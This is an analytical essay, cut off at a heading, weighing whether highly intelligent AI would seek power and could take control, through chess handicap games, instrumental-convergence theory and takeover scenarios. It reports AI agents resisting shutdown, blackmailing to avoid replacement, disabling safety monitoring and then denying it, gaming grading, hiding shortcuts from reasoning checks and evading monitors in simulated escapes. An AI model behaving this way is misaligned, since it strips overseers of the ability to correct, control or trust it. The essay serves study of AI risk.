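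Chess allows a cleaner test, because organisers can remove some of the stronger player's pieces and see how much skill makes up for the loss. Chess programs have long been far better than any human on equal terms. In 2020 the program Komodo played six games without one of its knights against the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, who won the match 5–1. A knight is usually counted as 3 of the 39 points of material each side starts with, so a handicap of about 8% was enough for a strong human to beat a superhuman player decisively.

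Later programs did much better. Developers trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces. An ordinary program chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will always find the best reply. When it is a knight down, it rates nearly every line as lost, so its ratings barely separate a tricky move from a dull one. The new versions are trained to expect mistakes, so they avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated. They have won most of their fast games against grandmasters while a knight down, including games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world. Another version starts without its queen, which is nearly a quarter of the total value of its pieces, and still beats many ordinary club players.

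The improvement came largely from a better model of human weakness, which seems relevant to a machine that manipulates people. But the results also depend heavily on the conditions. People do better when they have more time to think, and stronger players can hold on to smaller advantages. A player with only a king cannot win, however intelligent it is, because a king alone cannot deliver checkmate. An AI system with no money, no accounts and no one willing to act for it would be close to that position, though few people now build AI agents that way.

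Chess is also a closed game. Both players see the whole board, and neither can add pieces, win over the opponent's pieces or switch off the opponent. Some of the differences from the real world favour people, who own the power stations that a machine would need. Others favour a machine, since outside chess the weaker side can gain resources without capturing them from its opponent. The piece-odds games are therefore good evidence that skill can substitute for resources up to a point, but they provide no evidence of where that point lies in politics or war.

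### Is power what matters?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reject the comparison argument. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that intelligence "is not the property at stake" and that people should ask about power, "the ability to modify one's environment". They argue that humans gained most of their power from technology, with hardly any change to their brains, and that AI is another technology. They don't think AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people who are using it.

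The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds to the argument that intelligence is too vague to put on one scale. It cites a tongue-in-cheek 2017 paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since a long thin snake is larger than a person in one way and smaller in another, but a jumbo jet is larger than either. Likewise, Mozart was definitely more intelligent than a tree shrew, even though it may be pointless to ask whether he was more intelligent than Einstein.

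This answers the complaint about vagueness but not the point about power. Someone can agree that Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew and still ask what he could have done to one that had an army. The AI Futures Project itself says it isn't sure how much the disagreement over the word matters.

The comparison between AI and *people with AI* is harder to dismiss. If every advance in AI also strengthens the people who use it, the gap between the two may stay small. Grace, who makes the same argument, expects people with AI tools to keep up with independent agents on large one-off tasks such as advanced science, where it hardly matters if the person takes an hour to consult the tool. Agents would have the advantage when events move quickly. Norbert Wiener's worry about speed applies here, because a person who has to approve each step slows the team down. In chess, a human partner used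 to improve a program's play but now adds very little.

The argument also depends on the tools continuing to serve their users. A government that relied on AI to warn it about AI would be less well protected than it thought if the warning systems were misaligned too.

Narayanan and Kapoor made their view testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, says that these predictions are failing or soon will fail. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). The prediction about teams has held so far, but only narrowly. In a separate comparison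 on questions from May to August, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026).

Patel accepts that power and intelligence are different but still expects AI to become powerful. He thinks automated firms will beat everyone else through ordinary capitalist competition, without any single mind outthinking humanity. He compares them with Britain in the industrial revolution. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but a country with many people like him built an empire. A reader replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI, each with a physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people, could pursue a shared goal in ways that no human could prevent. The reader may be right, but that argument relies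 heavily on the copies' numbers and unity, not just on their intelligence.

### Do the benefits of intelligence run out?

The writer Richard Hanania, in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, argues that extra intelligence soon stops helping with most problems. Some, such as multiplying five by five, are so easy that being cleverer adds nothing. Others are so hard that nobody can solve them, such as predicting the size of the world economy in 2250, or making Xi Jinping resign as leader of China, move to America and dream of playing cornerback for the Kansas City Chiefs. He thinks people overrate intelligence because they pay attention to the narrow band of problems that some people can solve and others can't.

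Hanania counts taking over the world among the problems that are too hard for an AI. Programs mastered chess by playing against themselves an enormous number of times, which worked because a simulated game of chess is the same as a real one. To practise taking over the world, a machine would need an accurate model of society, and it could check that model only by acting in the real one. Society also gets complicated quickly as the number of people grows, since three guests at a party form 3 pairs and six form 15. Hanania says he is a novice on AI and has low confidence in this argument.

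The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related point in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he writes that people gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against reality, and that running an algorithm faster is no substitute. Narayanan similarly concludes in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on his work with Kapoor, that "most tasks aren't like chess". Human ability in chess is limited by computation, which machines have in abundance, but in medical research it is limited by knowledge, which has to come from trials.

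The Xi Jinping example is less persuasive than it looks, because it specifies one absurd outcome in detail, while a machine seeking power could settle for any of many outcomes. People have also taken over countries without a simulation of society. They had allies and a sense of what to do next, and they corrected their mistakes as they went. Hanania considers a machine that works this way and replies that each step is harder than the last, and that the delay gives people time to respond and to build other AI systems to stop it. This seems to me the stronger part of his argument, but it depends on people noticing in time.

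Speed could also give a machine an advantage where better ideas bring diminishing returns. Even if its ideas were no better than a good strategist's, having them a hundred times as fast would matter in any contest where thinking is the slow part. It would matter much less in a drug trial, where patients take months to recover however fast anyone thinks. Grace adds that in some competitions, such as an arms race or a court case, being slightly better than the opponent can be worth a great deal, and there may be no natural stopping point. Noughts and crosses does have a limit, since nobody can do better than a perfect human player. But opponents can improve as well. She imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defence lawyers, with verdicts staying much the same.

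Physical laws also limit what a superintelligence could do, even with arbitrarily large amounts of computing, so *The Power of Intelligence* questions the common assumption that its power would be practically unbounded. Grace gives weather forecasting as a likely example, because the weather is chaotic and AI probably can't predict it much further ahead than people can. These limits don't guarantee that people are safe. To overpower humanity, a machine would need to be sufficiently better than people at the things that matter, and that level of ability could be far below any physical limit.

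### Would the advantage be big enough?

Grace herself doubts that a machine slightly cleverer than a human would invent slightly better weapons than humanity has, because humanity's weapons are produced by a whole society. The Manhattan Project took roughly a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the century, worked on it. She argues that a single AI somewhat above the human level would contribute a lot to some research projects but would otherwise buy its technology from the same society as everyone else.

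An AI system might not even be able to buy anything, because people pay the company that owns it for its work and it acquires no savings. Employers also have reason to prefer a slightly worse worker whose motives they understand. In the world Grace describes, AI systems are clever and everywhere, but they own no property, cannot vote, and are too widely distrusted to gain much power.

The usual answer is that nobody will build just one AI system. A company can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow, and unlike people, the copies don't have to be raised and educated. A hundred thousand copies would match the workforce of the Manhattan Project, and they would not need to sleep. Grace accepts that a large enough group of AI systems could make great progress, since her point was that only something the size of a society can do what a society does. Her objection is therefore about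 timing and numbers, and it has much less force against a world with millions of capable agents than against a single, highly intelligent system.

It matters who the copies work for. If they serve thousands of different customers, they resemble a labour force, and the profits make their owners powerful. Intelligence alone would not make the copies a threat to human control as a group. They would also have to share goals that set them against people, or people would have to depend on them so completely that the owners no longer had real control.

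### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

Step 3, that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves, has become much easier to believe. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. djbinder's LessWrong analysis *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. No human had been able to solve these problems, so at least in mathematics, the human level was far below the point where more intelligence stops helping.

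Mathematics is also an exception to Grace's argument about scale, as she foresaw in a footnote. Suppose the best mathematicians can solve problems up to difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10. Then all of humanity together can't solve a 10 either, and the first machine to do so has surpassed all of humanity, though it is only a little better than the best mathematician.

Gaining power is rarely like doing mathematics, where people can check a proof without running an experiment or persuading anyone to cooperate, and sometimes very quickly. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample, found with the AI model Fable, was extremely quick to verify, although brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. A plan for gaining control of a government cannot be checked this way, and a failed attempt alerts the opposition. *Artificial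 Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that general intelligence cannot be reduced to a single quantity, so excellence at one type of task does not justify assuming broad ability.

Some mathematical discoveries could bring power. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in an older form of RSA, an encryption method that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. One of them lets an attacker bypass older protections on digital signatures, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026). Someone who could forge signatures could impersonate a bank or a software supplier. In this case the company running the agents published the result, and anyone still using the old keys can replace them.

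## Would a highly intelligent machine seek power?

A machine that can forge a bank's signature threatens the bank only if the machine, or someone using it, has a reason to forge it. Power would help with most goals an AI agent might have, so capable agents have some reason to seek it. But existing arguments do not show that capable agents would usually seek power, let alone that they would continue until humanity had lost control. AI agents have already broken rules and blocked attempts to switch them off, but they seem to have done so mostly to finish a task.

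### Intelligence without ambition

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, intelligence helped our ancestors compete for status but does not create a drive to dominate, just as horns help some animals fight but do not make them want to. AI systems never went through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct, so LeCun and Zador think they will have whatever goals people give them.

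LeCun and Zador give the examples of elephants and orangutans, which are both highly intelligent. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and female orangutans do not seek dominance either. Males of both species do sometimes fight for access to females, so LeCun and Zador conclude that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. But the males' behavior also suggests that animals fight when there is something to gain, and an AI system could have something to gain even though it has no hormones.

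In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He says human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals because natural selection is a competition. He also rejects Wiener's fear of machines that take their goals too literally, such as one that floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam. He argues that this scenario requires engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but cannot work out what its instructions meant.

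Pinker's own maxim counts against that last point. A machine might understand exactly what people meant without having any motive to do it, just as an accountant can understand the purpose of a tax law and still look for a way round it.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, updates the objection for language models. He traces all the values of living things to their need to keep feeding and repairing themselves to stay alive. A language model has no such need. It produces text for other people and takes its goals from their prompts. It also picks up human values along with human knowledge, since the text it learns from contains both. This may be less comforting than Heylighen thinks, because people have also written a great deal about ambition, revenge and the fear of death.

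The evolutionary objection is a good answer to anyone who infers from the gorilla problem that a more intelligent species must want to be in charge, but it removes only one reason for expecting machines to seek power.

### The robot that fetches coffee

When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, joined the discussion. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion.

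Russell described a robot that lives in a tiny simulated world and is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person in that world might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the risk that the person will switch it off. It presses the button because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off, not because anyone gave it hatred or a survival instinct.

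LeCun had five replies:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to protect itself.
2. Only an unbelievably stupid engineer would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards.
3. Engineers can add new safeguards when they discover bad behaviour.
4. Any machine is physically vulnerable, and a virus can kill a person although it is far less intelligent.
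5. A second machine designed only to stop the first would win if it had similar computing resources.

The replies about physical weakness and a second machine concern whether a rogue machine would succeed, not whether it would try. The point about delivered coffee holds for any errand with a definite end, but not for a robot whose job is to keep an office supplied with coffee, or for an agent that manages a warehouse for years.

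Zador doubted that pressing the button was the best plan even for the coffee robot. A robot that attacks people risks retaliation, and an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. With the force field, people would lose control of the robot, though nobody would get hurt.

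LeCun compared leaving out safeguards to building a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid. Russell thought people did it all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook no longer tried to maximise clicks, and Russell pointed out that it had stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, in a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both of them, because engineers do give powerful systems bad objectives but can also correct them if the system allows it.

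An objective can be bad just because it leaves something out. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Russell's explanation that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values if that helps even slightly. For example, a delivery robot whose objective includes speed but not noise or broken china might be very fast, but also very loud and likely to break china.

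Bengio thought the disagreement was mainly about whether people can solve misalignment. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving it, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's existence.

### Different goals, the same means

The general version of Russell's point is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek power, resources and survival because these help with almost any goal. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would try to improve themselves, acquire resources, protect themselves from harm and keep their goals from being modified. He called these drives and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

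An agent trying to cure malaria, one trying to calculate the digits of pi and one trying to make paperclips could all use more computers and electricity. None of them could continue after somebody switched it off, and each would do less towards its original goal if somebody gave it a different one.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) combined this idea with what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. LeCun, Zador and Pinker hold a very similar view when they say that intelligence does not supply goals. They conclude that a brilliant machine need not be hostile, while Bostrom concludes that it need not be kind either. He argues that if its goals are unknown, people should look at what would be useful for most goals, and he infers that many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Most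 of the later criticism is about that inference.

Heylighen objects that instrumental convergence assumes an unrealistic kind of mind, in which one overriding goal determines every step. Any real situation offers too many possible steps for an agent to check, however fast its computers. An agent that set out to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, sunspots and nesting birds as well as people. People cope because their many separate values and habits filter out most options before they think about them. Language models have learned similar filters from people, so Heylighen thinks a model designing a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material.

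He is probably right about the flesh. But an agent doesn't need a complete list of obstacles to notice an obvious one, such as a notice that it will be switched off in five minutes. Filters learned from people would also let through methods that people find natural, such as asking for a bigger budget or getting around an annoying rule.

Heylighen makes one exception to his optimism. If AI agents could copy themselves with small variations, those best at spreading would multiply and might start competing with people for electricity. The agents would then be undergoing the natural selection that LeCun and Zador say machines have not undergone.

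Philosophers also dispute individual items on the list of useful means. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They reason that an agent that gives up a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it has, since it no longer has that one. This argument seems incomplete for an agent that cares about the future. While a machine still wants paperclips, it has a reason to refuse a new goal that it foresees will lead to fewer of them.

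### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made instrumental convergence part of a longer argument in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The argument has six steps, all about what happens by 2070. Carlsmith gave a rough probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents that plan | 65% |
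| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost power altogether | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

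Giving each step its own probability makes it easy to see where people disagree. LeCun would give a low figure for the step about alignment, because he expects engineers to build in safeguards. But multiplying many estimates can mislead, because a small change in each one makes a large difference to the product, and few people have good grounds for choosing 65% over 45%.

Instrumental convergence supports the step in which misaligned agents seek power. It also supports the step about alignment, because it would be hard to find a useful goal that power didn't help achieve. Carlsmith, quoted by Tarsney, says power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". That makes its usefulness hard to deny, but for the same reason we can infer little from it alone about what any particular agent will do.

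### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and four colleagues tried to express the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple example of the idea, an agent can move from its starting point to any one of four states, one of which is shutdown, and must then stay there forever. Because nobody knows what the agent wants, each state is given a random reward, drawn in the same way for all four. Each state is then equally likely to be the best, so the agent does better by avoiding shutdown in three cases out of four.

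Counting arrangements gives the same result. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states, and shutdown receives the 4 in six of them. In each of those six, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any other state produces an arrangement in which the agent should avoid shutdown. The three possible swaps for each of the six produce the remaining 18 arrangements.

Turner and colleagues define power as the average ability to collect future reward from a given position:

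POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from then on. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over all the rewards the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent gets for being in its present state, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

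In the example, suppose each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 0.5, the average of one random reward. The starting point has a power of 0.8, the average of the highest of four such rewards.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a simplified account of the general result. Let F(s) be the set of futures open to the agent from state s, where each future records how much time the agent spends in each state, with later time counting for less. Suppose that after relabelling some states in pairs, everything in F(s′) also appears in F(s). Then, for any discount rate,

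POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ)

The symbol "≥most" means that if you shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles give s more power than s′ as the reverse. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for actions. When two actions lead to separate parts of the world, the one that leads to more options is at least as likely to be best under most shuffles. An agent cannot leave shutdown, so most shuffles favour avoiding it.

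The theorem applies to ideal agents that maximize a given reward. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents which care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad does not dispute the mathematics, but he denies that it supports Carlsmith's argument. He thinks that people use "instrumental convergence" for three different claims:

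- Power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- They will probably pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. So people can find something useful without pursuing it by every available means, and they can pursue it in moderation. Thorstad very much hopes to receive his salary every month, but he thinks most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing. Carlsmith's argument depends on the claim about catastrophe, which the usefulness of power does not establish.

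Defenders of the argument usually respond by appealing to misalignment, since a misaligned agent might not share Thorstad's moral objections to disempowering humanity. Thorstad replies that only extreme misalignment would make an AI willing to do so. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly a threat. A threatening AI would have to care far too little about humanity's disempowerment, or care so much about something else that nothing could outweigh it.

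Thorstad argues that the standard examples of AI systems with bad goals come from very simple systems. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad doubts that a language model would behave like this, because it understands what people want. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence looking for a cancer cure, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave the right moral reasons.

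This answer is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in a conversation and act differently when working as an agent on a difficult job. Thorstad himself observes that a system planning to disempower people would not benefit from revealing its plan. His point about simple systems has been weaker since 2026, when examples also came from agents built on far more capable models.

Thorstad also raises three objections to using Turner's theorem, one of which is that avoiding shutdown is very different from taking over. If a machine is already trying to disempower people, its resistance to shutdown explains why they cannot switch it off, but not why it was trying to disempower them in the first place. An agent might keep its options open for a benign purpose, such as saving the whales.

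One objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The agent can move freely among them but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that going there is the agent's best option under most shuffles of the rewards. In the example with four states, replacing shutdown with nine harmless states makes twelve states in total. A harmless state is then best in nine cases out of twelve, so the chance that the agent chooses one rises from 25% to 75%, although the rest of the world is unchanged.

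If defenders of the theorem accept the new count, engineers can easily fix the problem by building a Dreamland for their agents. If the defenders instead say that a sensible agent would see nine ways of counting sheep as much the same, they give up the counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

The best reply is to drop the assumption that the agent's goals are random. Companies want agents that get things done in the outside world, such as filling orders or finding drugs. Such an agent has no use for Dreamland, however many rooms it has, and it cannot fill orders after it is shut down. This reply makes the worry about shutdown more plausible, but it relies on what agents actually want, which Thorstad says the argument should have been about from the start.

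Thorstad's other objection is that shuffling an agent's rewards is no evidence of what that particular agent will do. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him prefer robbery, and if blackmail and murder were added to the options, most shuffles would make him prefer a crime. But he is no more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not give him values at random, and AI training does not assign them at random either. However, people have tested good upbringing over thousands of years, whereas developers often cannot tell what goals their training has produced.

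### What if the goals really were random?

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants the assumption that Thorstad attacks. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would probably do. His answer is that if she faces a single choice between two options, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one would bring her wealth or save her life, because she might want anything, including what the other option offers.

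Gallow does find three biases. Sia tends to choose options that leave less to chance, options that keep her desires as they are, and options that lead to more choices later.

The bias against chance comes from averaging. Suppose one option leads to a certain outcome, while another gives equal chances of four outcomes. The value Sia places on the certain outcome could be very high or very low. The value she places on the gamble is an average of four random numbers, so it usually falls near the middle. Gallow shows that if her desires are normally distributed, the spread of an option's possible values is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 1 for the certain outcome and ½ for the gamble. When there are at least three options, one with a narrow spread is less likely to be ranked first, but also less likely to be ranked last.

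None of the biases amounts to a wish for power. Gallow illustrates this with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices, so if her desires are random and all else is equal, she will probably play. An agent that favours having more choices may therefore risk its life.

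Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false" but contains some truth.

Tarsney partly defends the thesis by defining power as the ability to bring about a wider range of results. If one option lets an agent with random goals do everything another option would and more, the agent is more likely than not to take it. If the option improves its control over every kind of result, the agent is almost certain to take it and will even accept some risk to get it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a surviving agent can usually choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do.

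Most real options, however, involve a trade-off, so an option that gives one agent more power may give another less. Tarsney proves this with a choice that has four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's chance to a half, leaving the rest at a sixth each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with any other should take the first option, which makes it certain to be happy instead of five-sixths likely. An agent that will settle for only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a chance of a half instead of a third. Nobody can say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

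Tarsney finds that the prediction works much better in one situation, when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Almost any goal then gives the agent a reason to seek that power, unless trying has serious downsides or the agent can already get most of what it wants. In a crowded world where nobody can hope for that much, the usefulness of power may predict little about what an agent will do.

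So an agent's motive to seek power depends partly on its chance of success. It might behave well only because a revolt would fail, and the same goals could give it reason to revolt if its prospects improved. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

Bales distinguishes power to do things from power over people, and Tarsney's definition covers only the first. Tarsney thinks agents have a reason to disempower one another when they want different things and won't give way.

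### What AI agents have done so far

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of the nonprofit Palisade Research, tested how language models respond to being switched off. They gave the models simple tasks on a computer that was going to shut down before the tasks were finished. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when instructed not to. In the worst case, they did so 97% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions.

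Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two researchers at Google DeepMind, examined an earlier version of this test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The models they tested stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions made clear that allowing it mattered more than finishing the tasks. This suggests the models had misjudged which instruction took priority and were not trying to stay alive. The finding is only partly reassuring, because workplace instructions are often unclear too.

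Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave 16 models control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's own models, tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left few other ways to avoid replacement, and language models are trained on many stories in which such a secret leads to blackmail.

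The artificial situations in experiments like these, which people often cite as a reason to dismiss the results, may make models look safer than they are if models behave better when they suspect a test. In a version of the experiment where Claude first considered whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it concluded that it was in a test.

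Incidents outside the laboratory do not have this problem. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

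OpenAI described two more cases on 20 October. Its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents kept pursuing a task when they should have stopped, but it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

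Over-persistence is consistent with instrumental convergence. Russell's coffee robot presses the button because it is over-persistent. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to an assignment are also a small example of agents pursuing power because it helps with another goal.

This still falls well short of Thorstad's claim about catastrophe. An agent that sought power in the way Carlsmith fears would probably gather more access than its task required, or keep it for later. The agents at Hugging Face had an immediate use for what they sought. The false denial is more troubling because it could help an agent avoid correction, although language models also misreport their work for more ordinary reasons. Nor can we use the nineteen cases to estimate how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and we would also need to know how many tasks its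 agents carried out.

Google reported more encouraging results for its Gemini 4 Argon model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) says the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. In rare cases during training, it did try to game its grading. This is not the same as seeking power, but a system that is trying to get a high grade has some reason to interfere with whoever awards it.

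Google also reported that during one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A model may therefore be seeking power even if its written reasoning never mentions it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated confinement, more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Because the models were following instructions, this is evidence of their ability, not their motives. But if Tarsney is right that an agent has more reason to seek power when it is more likely to get it, the good behaviour of agents that had little chance of gaining much power is weak evidence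 of how agents with a better chance would behave.

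## How could AI take control against human wishes?

An agent has more reason to seek power when it has a good chance of getting it, which depends on the means available. The best-known accounts of an AI takeover explain how a machine could escape its makers better than they explain how it could then rule people. Researchers have started to measure the early steps. AI systems now out-persuade expert humans in text conversations and can break into well-protected computers. There is hardly any evidence on whether such abilities would let an AI take control of a society.

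### Three accounts of a takeover

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a takeover in four phases. Researchers build an AI that still needs their help. It becomes better than they are at improving AI, and improves itself until it is superintelligent. It then prepares in secret, behaving well while it talks or hacks its way out of confinement and gathers resources. Finally, once nobody can stop it, it strikes openly, perhaps with microscopic machines it has invented.

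*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, gives institutions a larger role. A fictional American company automates its own research with AI, with a Chinese rival close behind. Staff find signs that their best model is misaligned, but a committee narrowly votes to keep using it because of the race. The model designs a successor that is loyal to it and not to the company. Officials come to trust the successor and let it build a huge robot industry, partly to keep up with China. It makes a deal with the Chinese AI and in 2030 kills humanity with biological weapons. In a second ending, the committee votes the other way and people stay in charge.

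Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells the story of a model called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it before it becomes superintelligent. It obtains money and works through people, many of whom don't know who they are working for. It releases a disease that causes cancer, and the survivors, who need AI to find treatments, give it more and more computing power. Robots replace the missing workers. Eventually Sable becomes superintelligent and no longer needs people.

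| Account | Steps it explains | Steps it leaves to the AI being clever enough |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Why a weak AI would hide its aims; how it could improve itself | Escaping confinement; inventing a decisive weapon; striking everywhere at once |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Why people keep using a suspect model; how it gets into government, factories and the armed forces | Making its successor loyal to it; winning officials' trust; designing the weapons |
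| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | How an escaped model could pay for help; why people would come to need it | Staying hidden; designing the disease; inventing technology that replaces people |

In the two later accounts, people do much of the work for the machine, either because they want to beat a rival or because they are desperate for a cure. That makes the middle of each story easier to believe than the middle of Bostrom's, in which the machine mostly bypasses people. But all three end with an invention that nobody knows how to make, and in each case the invention means the machine never has to govern millions of people who want to be rid of it.

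### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares offer Sable's story only as an illustration and do not expect events to follow it. They defend the gaps in the story by comparing it to a chess game between an amateur and a master, in which the amateur can foresee the defeat but not the moves. Someone who could predict all of the master's moves would play as well as the master, so Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people should expect not to see how a superintelligence would win. They make a similar point about an ice cube in hot water, which anyone can predict will melt although nobody can say where each molecule will go.

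Rendall and colleagues respond similarly to the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. They say that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine.

However, people would also fail to see any winning moves if there were none. A chess master will beat an amateur at chess but has no advantage at guessing coin tosses. We can predict the result of the chess game because we know that skill decides it and that the master has enough pieces to win. We don't know whether skill would decide a contest for control of a country, or whether an AI would have enough resources to win one.

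The defence changes what people who worry about an AI takeover have to show. It is reasonable to ask them whether machines beat people at the activities that bring power, and how much machines would gain by winning, but not to ask for a complete account of how a takeover would happen.

### Mass persuasion

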